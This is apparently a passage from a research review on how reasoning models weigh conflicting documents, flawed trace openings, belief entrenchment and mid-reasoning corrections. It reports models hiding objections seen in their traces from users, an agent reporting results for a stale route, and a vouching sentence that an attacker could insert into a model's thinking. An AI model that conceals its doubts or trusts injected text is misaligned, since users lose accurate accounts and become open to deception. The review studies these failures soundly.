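| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 77.1 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 5% → 10% |

If a source is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are about as scattered as the model's own, then on these averages GPT-5 should usually accept the source's answer when it hasn't reasoned and keep its own when it has. More resistance to such a source with thinking on would therefore be an improvement for GPT-5. The same increase would be hard to justify for Claude Sonnet 4, because its answers were no more reliable with thinking on.

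Averages can also hide questions on which reasoning does harm. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares Qwen3 models' answers to individual trivia questions with thinking on and off. Thinking corrected some wrong answers but also overturned some correct ones, even though the models were given no document. In an experiment on knowledge conflicts, if a model answers correctly with thinking off and then differently with thinking on and a document present, the reasoning alone may have changed the answer. Experimenters therefore also need the model's answer with thinking on and no document.

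### Reasoning models and failed searches

If better recall helps models hold on to correct answers, reasoning models should do well when a search returns poor documents. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources, and tested four reasoning models and four ordinary ones. Each model answered first from memory and then with the five top-ranked documents from a search system.

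On questions that a model had answered correctly from memory but for which the search failed to return the right documents, the reasoning models still answered 82.1% to 90.0% correctly, compared with 68.2% to 77.8% for the ordinary models. On questions that a model had got wrong from memory but for which the search succeeded, the reasoning models answered 84.4% to 88.2% correctly, about the same as the ordinary models' 82.3% to 87.7%. The reasoning models were therefore better at keeping correct answers and no worse at accepting corrections, which is not what one would expect if reasoning simply made models stubborn.

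The two groups consist of different models, so the comparison can't show that reasoning was responsible. The groups also overlapped on another measure, the rate of wrong answers across all failed searches. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, answered wrongly 18.3% of the time, about the same as GPT-5 and less often than R1 (25.7%).

A failed search also didn't usually produce contradicting evidence, since the documents could be irrelevant or incomplete without supporting a rival answer. Some probably contained the right answer, because after a failed search models still correctly answered 40% to 54% of the questions they had gotten wrong from memory. Ignoring an irrelevant document is easier than rejecting a fluent passage that argues for a particular wrong answer, so these results don't conflict with R1's 78% rate of following false passages.

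### Documents also change the length of the trace

The evidence a model is given affects how much it writes. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's responses averaged 199 tokens with a correct passage and 1,311 with an irrelevant one. Comparing a model's shorter and longer traces would be easier than changing its reasoning settings, but any link between length and resistance could then come from the evidence.

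They also gave R1, without instructions, 32 short texts labelled positive or negative, with some labels deliberately reversed, and asked it to label a new text. The table shows how often R1 gave the new text its original label.

| Examples with reversed labels (%) | New texts given their original label (%) | Average trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 407 |
| 25 | 94 | 769 |
| 50 | 74 | 1,542 |
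| 75 | 30 | 2,412 |
| 100 | 6 | 1,184 |

R1's reasoning traces were longest when three-quarters of the labels were reversed. One such trace included the hypothesis that the labels depended on how many times the letter "e" appeared. Despite the long traces, R1 usually followed the reversed majority instead of the labels' ordinary meaning. When every label was reversed, the traces were half as long and R1 followed the reversal even more often. Differences in length among these responses mostly reflected how mixed the evidence was.

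Long inputs can shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B's average trace on mathematics problems fell from 8,003 tokens to 3,762 when the problems came with a long input. With thinking mode off, its responses shortened by only 19%. Do and colleagues also found that reasoning models wrote shorter traces when they had retrieved documents to read. Adding a long contradicting document may therefore cut the reasoning by half even when the effort setting is held constant, so experimenters need to report how much the model actually wrote.

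### What the trace reveals about a changed answer

Even if experiments on length are inconclusive, a trace might show why a model kept or dropped its answer. Jeripity Venkata collected 71 pairs of opposite answers and found that the visible reasoning in them was 96% as similar as when the answers agreed, which is discouraging. Reasoning about unrelated questions was less than a fifth as similar as in the opposite-answer pairs.

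The 96% figure is less striking than it looks, partly because such scores largely reflect subject matter. Two responses about Tsutomu Seki will both mention comets, whatever they conclude. There were also few pairs per model: 13 for Gemini and 7 for Claude with thinking on, and 3 for R1. GPT-4o, with 12 pairs, was the only model whose reasoning reliably differed when its answer did. In some pairs, it stated a specific fact, such as a birthplace, in one response and said in the other that it had no specific knowledge.

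Thinking mode did not make the visible reasoning more informative. The separate traces differed more between opposite answers than the visible reasoning did (a similarity of 0.709 against 0.787), but Gemini accounted for nearly all of this gap. A model's self-rated confidence was a somewhat better guide to whether it would follow the document. On obscure subjects, models that gave a lower rating were more likely to do so. Claude was a partial exception, since it often followed the document with high confidence after being told to rely on its own knowledge.

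Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave the models multiple-choice questions that every model usually answered correctly, along with a document supporting a wrong answer. On most of the question sets, the models chose the document's answer more often than their own. They told the user about the conflict in only about a third of responses, and were much more likely to keep the correct answer when they did.

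Gemini and two open models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their traces than in the explanations they gave to users, while Claude did the reverse. A user who sees only Gemini's final explanation will often miss an objection in its trace. Luo and colleagues did not vary reasoning effort, so they can't tell whether the traces made the models more or less likely to follow the document.

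A model that objects to a claim in its reasoning trace doesn't always act on the objection. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a customer retention rate. One source supported its estimate with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, which is impossible for its sample of 2,400. When asked to review that claim alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the flaw every time. In the chat, it questioned the statistic in 29.4% of its traces, and in about half of those it endorsed the source anyway. In one trace, it called the interval suspicious but still gave the source "significant weight". It settled on 52% to 55%, much closer to that source's 49% than to the other sources' average of about 82%.

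Jeripity Venkata, by contrast, found only one of 2,263 responses in which the reasoning concluded that the document was wrong and the answer followed it. The two findings are compatible because a model can doubt a statistic without concluding that the source is wrong.

Telling the models what to check had mixed results. Pradhan and Goley gave them a list of the exact statistical errors to look for and measured how far each estimate moved from the other sources' average (0) towards the dissenting source (1). The list lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid. The researchers call this blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh because the drop was about twice as large for impossible statistics. The term fits GPT-5.4 no better, since its score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. It fits Qwen 32B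 even less, because the list made that model trust both kinds more.

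## How the opening of a reasoning trace steers its conclusion

A mistake near the start of a reasoning trace can affect everything that follows. If a model begins a geometry problem by subtracting two lengths it should have added, each later calculation may use the wrong length. The final answer will then be wrong even if every other step is valid, unless the model rechecks the first one.

A wrong opening followed by a wrong answer doesn't prove that the opening caused the error. The model's weights may have made that answer likely before it wrote anything, and so produced both the opening and the conclusion. Hard problems also tend to produce both bad openings and wrong answers. Experimenters can rule out these explanations by changing the opening while keeping the model and the problem the same.

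### Changing the first step

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) first looked for a correlation between the first step of a reasoning trace and its conclusion. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They did this with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, since that word often marks a change of approach. For each trace, they made the model answer straight after this step and compared that answer with its final one.

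When the answer after the first step was wrong, the R1-trained model's final accuracy dropped by 40%. The drop was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest, so problem difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it. But some of these "incorrect" first steps may have been incomplete rather than mistaken, since a model that hadn't finished its working would also answer wrongly at this point.

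To test for a causal effect, the researchers took a model's correct final write-up of a problem, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. With the correct version, the R1-trained model answered 94.8% of problems correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 71.4%. With the altered version, those figures fell to 28.5% and 37.0%.

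These drops overstate the effect of a bad start. In the paper's printed example, the altered "first step" is a complete solution that correctly finds *m* = 100 and *n* = 13 but gives their sum as 103. The correct version ends with the right answer, 113. The experiment therefore compares a model given the right answer with one given a wrong answer, and includes no figure for a model given neither.

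Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that small models also tend to copy any answer stated in the text. Garcia gave models school-level mathematics problems together with correct working that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, and the R1-trained model that Liao and colleagues used was almost never right. The effect shrank with size, to 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. In another test, inserting errors into the last third of the working lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the working ended by stating the answer, but by only 4 points when it did not. Copying may explain less of the drop in Liao and colleagues' experiment, because their models could keep reasoning, whereas Garcia's had to answer immediately.

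Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaBoR, from openings that a model had written itself. They kept only openings from which two R1-trained models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, both failed to reach the right answer. This left 53 problems with one opening each, including the geometry mistake described above. Seven of eight open reasoning models did worse with the flawed opening than without it, by 3.7 to 11.4 points, or roughly two to six problems. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, was unaffected. These drops were much smaller than those in the altered-answer experiment, even though the selection favoured openings that are hard to recover from.

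Some of the openings may not be wrong. The paper marks supposed mistakes in two of them, but one of these is a correct assumption, that each small square in a 2 × 2 grid shares two of its four sides with other squares.

Another way to measure how firmly the start of a trace fixes the answer is to cut the trace partway through and have the model finish it again. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, testing five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems and keeping the first 75% of each trace. When the original answer was correct, the models reached it again 74% of the time, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and problem set. When it was wrong, they repeated it only 36% of the time, with a range from 14% to 62%. So the models usually did not repeat a wrong answer even when given three-quarters of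 the trace that had led to it, though the new answer could also be wrong. The figures cover only problems that a model solved on some attempts and not on others.

Both papers use these patterns to choose among traces. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens per problem, scored them with a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning, and continued only the best 16. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. Iwase and colleagues gave more weight to answers that reappeared after the cut. This typically matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with less than a quarter of the tokens. Neither method makes a model better at recovering from a mistake within a single trace.

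### When a trace settles on its answer

An early step is more likely to be decisive if the model settles on its answer early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for this point by stopping each trace after every sentence, making the model answer, and recording its confidence. In most traces, a single sentence caused most of the rise in confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This jump often came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma 4, but after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

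The models often went on to hedge and recheck, but this rarely changed the answer. To confirm that the later text mattered less, the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered numbers after the jump, and in 61% when they altered numbers before it. However, the second test was harsher because they also deleted everything after the jump, which left the model no intact text to recover from.

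Settling on an answer early isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that has solved a problem should keep its answer when it checks the working. Models also often consider another answer before the one they settle on. Many of gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics included another confident guess before the jump, and those traces were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens compared with 306). In Garcia's experiments, models settled on fewer than 5% of their answers early in the trace.

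Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, looked only at errors, so their measure is closer to one of harm. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, on multiple-choice questions about pictures. One question asks where a plant is from the viewpoint of a person sitting in the picture. The trace keeps repeating that the plant is to the left of some bricks, which is true for someone looking at the picture, and the model picks an answer containing "left".

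For each wrong answer, the researchers scored all the options before the trace and after each quarter of it. They counted the model as committed from the first point at which the eventual wrong option ranked first and stayed there. They called the commitment premature if it happened by the halfway point, as it did in 33.8% of errors. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before the trace began (0.285 to 0.268) and slightly behind after the first quarter (0.266 to 0.285).

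About two-thirds of the errors became stable only in the second half of the trace. The other third, the premature errors, includes any cases in which the wrong option was already ahead before the model wrote anything, and reasoning can't have caused those. Without the same measure for correct answers, we also can't tell whether early commitment makes an error more likely.

Pan and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one, left the trace unchanged, and measured how much support each option lost. By the end of the trace, the real picture was adding 0.074 to the correct option's score and only 0.015 to the wrong option's. The model was still using the picture, but the written reasoning outweighed it.

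To correct the imbalance, the researchers then shifted some of the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one) from the text about its chosen option to relevant parts of the picture while it wrote its final answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change corrected 7% to 18% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1% to 3% of right answers wrong. In a separate comparison, asking for the answer again raised accuracy by 0.4 points, while the full method raised it by 3.2.

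### Preferences that precede the trace

A model can also favour an answer before it writes the first step. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the model's internal activations, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning tokens. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The model then often justified the new decision in its reasoning trace instead of resisting it. In such cases the opening expresses a choice the model has in effect already made, so editing the opening may not remove the cause of the conclusion.

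Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, traced the influence of these early preferences through two stages. If *Q* is the question, *R* the written reasoning and *A* the answer, then

$$P(A, R \mid Q) = P(R \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, R)$$

The first factor describes how the model writes its reasoning, and the second how it uses that reasoning to choose an answer. A prior preference could distort either one. To measure this preference, Wan and colleagues had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and recorded the probability of each option. A preference is strong when nearly all the probability is on one option and weak when it is spread evenly.

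Most of Wan and colleagues' detailed analysis concerns Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions such as why people play the guitar. When the model strongly preferred one answer before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options, and more often supported the original choice. Reasoning also tended not to change whether its answer was correct. Reasoning slightly lowered the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%. Wan and colleagues suggest that everyday questions leave more room for bias because they depend more on implicit knowledge. However, OLMo2-7B improved by 14 percentage points on the same everyday questions, which they attribute to its weaker initial preferences.

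To isolate the second stage, they gave Mistral and OLMo2 each other's reasoning on questions where it contradicted the receiving model's preferred answer. The models followed this reasoning 38% to 51% of the time when their preferences were strong and 57% to 83% of the time when they were weak.

These results don't fully support the label "confirmation bias", since a more confident reasoner should need more evidence to change its answer. Some refusals to follow the other model's reasoning may also have been right, because the questions were selected without requiring that reasoning to be correct. The clearer sign of a problem is that Mistral tended to keep its answers when it was confidently wrong, since its reasoning did little to expose the mistake. None of the three models writes long traces with changes of approach, as reasoning models do, so the study can't show whether longer reasoning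 weakens the effect.

### Reverting to a familiar problem

A model can have a strong prior preference for a method as well as for an answer. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model concluded that the infertility must be temporary and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic puzzle. In another, the task is to measure 3 gallons, and one of the available jugs holds exactly 3 gallons.

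The test set has 84 altered mathematics problems, based on AIME and another collection, MATH500, and 80 altered puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four models that Jang and colleagues tested with thinking mode off and on.

| Model | Altered AIME, off → on | Altered MATH500, off → on | Altered puzzles, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
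| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 → 46.7 | 36.0 → 32.0 | 73.3 → 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 → 46.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 | 65.9 → 65.6 |

Thinking mode made both Qwen models much worse, and it also made Claude worse on the puzzles. The differences for Gemini, and for Claude on mathematics, are within the margin of error.

The early part of a response usually reflected the changed condition. Jang and colleagues used a separate model to compare the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution. By this check, Qwen3-32B's responses showed an understanding of the altered puzzle 96% of the time with thinking mode on and 84% with it off. Among the responses that passed, accuracy was 38% with thinking mode on and 74% with it off. Jang and colleagues also measured whether each paragraph was closer in meaning to the solution of the original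 problem or to that of the altered one. In the reasoning models' wrong responses, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the trace went on. So these failures often begin with a sound reading of the puzzle and drift back to the familiar method later.

When the researchers made Qwen3-32B stop reasoning and answer after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals. OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, did better on the altered MATH500 problems at high effort (38.5%) than at low effort (26.5%), so the length of the trace can't be the whole explanation. Telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors, or telling it to follow the problem exactly as written, helped somewhat but left most of its errors in place.

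Some of these "reversions" would be sensible outside an experiment. A person who asks how to fit a car into a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces has quite possibly misremembered the famous puzzle about a full one. The mathematics problems have a more basic flaw, which is that some of the answers are wrong. Of the six that the paper prints, three are faulty:

- One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and accepts x = −1, which makes the denominator zero.
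- Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84.
- A third asks for the least value of a sum that has no least value, because one of its terms can be any number greater than 1.

A model that reasoned carefully about these problems could be marked down for a correct answer. The puzzles mostly avoid this, and Qwen3-32B and Claude also show their largest drops on them.

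### Predicting where a belief will go

It is hard to identify belief entrenchment from a single trace, because growing more confident may be the correct response to good arguments. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looks for it across many traces instead. Under Bayesian reasoning, a rational reasoner can't predict which way its own belief will move on average, because if it expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident.

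Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and is about to look for a clue. The clue turns up 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The reasoner will therefore find the clue with probability 0.78, which would raise its belief to about 0.92. With probability 0.22 it will not find the clue, and its belief will fall to about 0.36. The average is 0.78 × 0.92 + 0.22 × 0.36, which is 0.8 again. The belief will probably rise a little, but a small chance of a large fall balances this. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale:

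$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0 \quad \text{for every } p$$

Here *b*<sub>prior</sub> is the earlier belief and Δ*b* is the later belief minus the earlier one. To test whether a model's beliefs behave this way, He and colleagues fitted a straight line through many pairs of beliefs:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 \, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the part of each update that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope β<sub>1</sub>. A slope of zero is what the Bayesian property predicts. A positive slope means that higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, and a negative slope means the reverse.

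Small slopes can add up over a reasoning trace, even when no new evidence arrives. If the slope is 0.05 per step around a mean of 0.5, each step changes a belief *b* by 0.05 × (*b* − 0.5), which increases its distance from 0.5 by 5%. A belief of 0.8 therefore rises to 0.815 after one step, 0.831 after two, and about 0.88 (0.5 + 0.3 × 1.05⁵) after five. A belief of 0.2 falls to about 0.12 after five steps.

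He and colleagues applied the measure to six models in three domains. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and OpenReview reviews. They ran each model without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question), with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told it to argue only for its existing belief, for a total of 54 setups using chain of thought.

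The slope was positive in 51 of the 54, and statistically significant in 48 of those 51. The three negative slopes all came from the OpenReview task with the system prompt to favour existing beliefs. That is odd, because this prompt should have produced the most entrenchment.

| Domain | Average over 18 setups | V3, no system prompt | R1, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
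| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.050 |
| OpenReview | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.068 |

The OpenReview average seems to leave out the minus signs. With them, it is 0.057. Scores were lowest in forecasting either way, and highest for opinions, which often have no correct answer to check against.

In forecasting, setups with slopes further from zero also made worse predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the fitted line for chain-of-thought forecasts, a slope of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 with one that was worse. Each data point was one combination of model, prompt and reasoning method, so this correlation between setups doesn't prove that entrenchment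 caused the errors. The correlation did not appear in OpenReview, and the researchers suggest that this is because acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

### Other sources of a positive slope

A cautious opening can produce a positive slope even if the reasoning that follows is unbiased. Suppose a model's weights support probabilities of 90% for some claims and 10% for others. If it opens with hedged statements that suggest 70% and 30%, then ends with its full view, every high belief rises by 20 points and every low one falls by 20. The slope is 1, although the model's underlying view never changed. An opening only 5% closer to 50% than the final view still gives a slope of about 0.05. Such a model violates the martingale property in what it writes, but the remedy would be a less cautious opening, and more openness to evidence wouldn't help.

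Accuracy can help tell the two explanations apart. If hedging were the whole explanation, final beliefs should be clearly more accurate than initial ones. If reasoning were raising confidence without good grounds, final beliefs should be overconfident. He and colleagues found that updates tended to move slightly towards the truth, which suggests some useful reasoning. But the forecasting result suggests overconfidence in the setups with higher slopes, so both effects could be present.

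The study's measure of belief is also a concern. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read each trace and assigned a probability after every step. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly reflects how persuasive the text was to the judge. The judge also saw all the steps at once. If the ending influenced its earlier ratings even slightly, that alone would create a positive slope. Suppose a rational reasoner starts every question at 0.5 and ends at either 0.7 or 0.3. A judge that has seen the ending might rate the start as 0.52 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, and the starting belief would then predict the direction of every update.

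The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. This is good agreement about levels of belief, but hindsight could still have affected the ratings, because the other judges did the same task and may have made the same mistake. Having judges rate each step before they see the next would be a better test.

The study also gave the models no new evidence while they reasoned, so it can't show whether they would keep a conclusion after reading a document that refuted it.

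He and colleagues did not study reinforcement-trained reasoning systematically, but R1 was among their six models. Without a system prompt, it scored lower in all three domains than V3, which shares its base model. In further analysis, they found that R1 was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other models and that its updates were more likely to move towards the truth. This is evidence against the idea that training for reasoning makes a model more entrenched. But the scores are per step, so the total effect depends on how many steps each model writes. At V3's ChangeMyView slope of 0.116, five steps would increase a belief's distance from the mean by about 73%. At R1's slope of 0.050, the same increase would take about eleven steps.

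## New information that arrives in the middle of reasoning

Evidence often changes while a model is still working. A user may correct a mistake in the question, or a programmer may change a file that an agent is editing. Researchers study such interruptions by stopping a model partway through its reasoning, inserting new information, and letting it continue.

### Correcting a question partway through

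Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, altered published problems so that their answers changed. In one problem, 40 pupils try an escape room in groups of 8, with 45 minutes per group, which takes 225 minutes in total. The altered version has 48 pupils in groups of 6, which takes 360 minutes. The model starts on the altered version and later receives a correction that restores the original numbers, so the right answer becomes 225.

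The experiment has two stages:

$$M(q) \to r_{:X} \qquad \text{and then} \qquad M(q,\, r_{:X},\, u) \to (r'_{X:},\, a')$$

Here *M* is the model, *q* the altered question, *r*<sub>:X</sub> the reasoning trace up to the cut, and *u* the correction. The researchers had the model write a whole trace, then cut it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. They inserted the correction there, between tags marking it as an update. The system prompt had told the model to expect such updates. The model then wrote the rest of its reasoning, *r*′<sub>X:</sub>, and an answer, *a*′. The researchers compared this answer with the answer to the corrected question.

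The problems came from two easier mathematics sets (GSM8K and MATH-500), the AIME competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Because the corrected questions had all been published, a model might have remembered the answers instead of using the correction. To check this, the researchers ran the models on the altered questions with no correction, and almost none of the answers matched the original ones.

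Corrections lowered accuracy by up to 60%, and late ones lowered it the most. The pattern was similar when the researchers cut Qwen3-8B's traces only at paragraph breaks, and when they compared traces by absolute length.

In one programming task, a jury scored bands in the range [0, *y*], and the correction changed the range to [1, *y*]. The model reread the problem, saw the original range, and went back and forth between the two. But a correction always contradicts the text it corrects, so the disagreement was no reason to doubt the correction.

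Wu and colleagues call this behaviour self-doubt, although the model doubts the user's correction rather than itself. They used GPT-5 to check the wrong answers for such doubt, and it flagged about 80% of them. On 50 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5's labels matched theirs 88% of the time. However, the 80% figure comes from traces cut 30% of the way through, and the largest drops in accuracy came from later cuts. GPT-5 also checked only wrong answers, so we don't know how often models doubted a correction and then used it anyway.

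Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, showed much more doubt about corrections than gpt-oss-20b did, and doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming. But Qwen3 had particular trouble using corrections to programming tasks, so doubt is probably not the only problem.

### Work to undo, or suspicion of the source

When a correction arrives late, the model has more reasoning to undo. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often settles on an answer around the middle of its trace, so by the 90% cut a trace may already contain a confident answer to the old question and some checking of that answer.

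The model may also treat the correction as suspicious because it appears inside the model's own thinking, where users can't normally write. This is reasonable, since an attacker who could insert text there could also copy the update tags.

To reduce the doubt, Wu and colleagues surrounded the correction with a few sentences written in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This removed the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. A paraphrase of the added sentences worked about equally well.

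This result seems to support the suspicion explanation, but besides vouching for the source, the added text said that the model needed to update its reasoning and then introduced the updated reasoning. The researchers didn't test the claim of verification by itself, so the instruction to start revising may have caused much of the effect. The model also hadn't verified anything itself. An attacker could add the same sentence to a false correction, so a model that trusts that sentence becomes easier to deceive as well as easier to correct.

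Another way to make the source clear is to end the thinking and send the correction as an ordinary user message. This worked better than inserting the correction without the added sentences, but slightly worse than inserting it with them. The difference between the two better methods was largest for Magistral on the easier problems. The source of a correction therefore probably matters, but sending a user message also changes the format. Qwen3 and Magistral often had trouble formatting their responses after the new message, which may explain why it didn't help more.

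Wu and colleagues also tested whether shorter reasoning would help, using Chain of Draft, which makes a model reason more compactly. Qwen3-8B still expressed doubt about corrections on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and its accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary reasoning. This is evidence that length isn't the only cause. A written conclusion could still have an effect, because a short draft can also contain an answer to the old question.

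### Doubt as a protection

The same kind of doubt helps when the inserted text is false. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors and irrelevant text into the traces of nine open models, on problems all nine could solve. They used the same five insertion points as Wu and colleagues and had each model continue eight times. In most conditions, most of a model's continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem.

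In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs responded "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the condition given in the problem. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose just after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences.

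When the researchers instead paraphrased the trace in a more assertive style, the share fell to about 8% and accuracy dropped more consistently than with any other change. They had checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning, so the loss of doubt is a plausible cause. Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions and penalising self-doubt. But if the penalty doesn't distinguish true corrections from false text, it could remove a useful defence against false text.

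False insertions did more harm early in the trace, while true corrections did more harm late. Both patterns would make sense if a model gives more weight to its earlier reasoning as that reasoning grows. Correct earlier reasoning would then help the model resist a false insertion, but reasoning written before the question changed would mislead it. Suspicion of the source doesn't by itself explain either pattern.

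Early insertions may also do harm because the model has not yet restated its question. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted models with the opening of a trace about a different question. Models recovered least often when the interruption came at the very start. Keeping the first paragraph of the original trace, which usually restates the question, noticeably improved recovery in most models.

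Their interruptions were also much longer, about a fifth of a full trace, and models recovered from them less often. On mathematics problems that all 15 models could normally solve, the average recovery rate was 74.9%. It ranged from 98.4% for the small Qwen3-1.7B to 29.3% for the much larger LIMO-32B, so ability on ordinary problems predicted recovery poorly.

### Correct solutions that models disregard

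Models sometimes ignore new text even when it contains the solution. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three models problems from AIME 2024 and split the models' reasoning traces wherever the words "Wait" or "Alternatively" appeared. At each split, they inserted the full correct solution, usually starting with "Alternatively" so that it read like the model's own idea.

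After receiving a correct solution in the middle of their reasoning, the models often kept reasoning at length and sometimes discarded it. On one problem, a model took nearly 3,000 tokens to accept the correct answer of 315, and did so only "given the time I have". Nothing marked the solution as coming from outside, so suspicion of a user's message can't explain this behaviour.

The study is small and doesn't report how often the models rejected the solutions. It mainly counts the tokens written after the solution appeared, and the models may have used some of those tokens for sensible checking. In one case, a model began to accept the solution quickly and consistently only after 17 of its own steps, the opposite of what one would expect if earlier work always interfered.

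Li and Goyal removed the earlier work. They chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and started its trace with part of a correct solution from a stronger model. On mathematics problems this hard for all ten models tested, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help. On problems chosen separately for each model, success rates were 20% to 35%, but an average of 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the right answer, and models often rejected even those partial solutions. Success rates were higher in programming, at up to 47.3% on the shared problems, but most of the partial solutions there already contained the answer.

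The models hadn't written any earlier steps, so attachment to such steps can't explain these failures. A more likely explanation is that a model that can't solve a problem also struggles to recognise a correct solution. This would also explain why correct working helped much more in Liao and colleagues' experiment, which used problems that a model had already solved.

The models' own answers to these problems had been wrong at least seven times out of eight, so they should have given almost any alternative more weight, even though rejecting a solution one can't check can be reasonable. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also reports that models resist outside feedback. It rules out confidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but doesn't identify another cause.

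### Interrupted agents

When a user corrects an agent, the old request may remain in the agent's environment as well as in its reasoning. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point to Randyland. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route.

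Zou and colleagues tested six models on 165 web tasks in which the user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. These updates arrived as ordinary user messages, usually 60% of the way through the task, and the models often used them successfully. With corrections, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 86 tasks that it failed without them, and failed only one that it completed without them.

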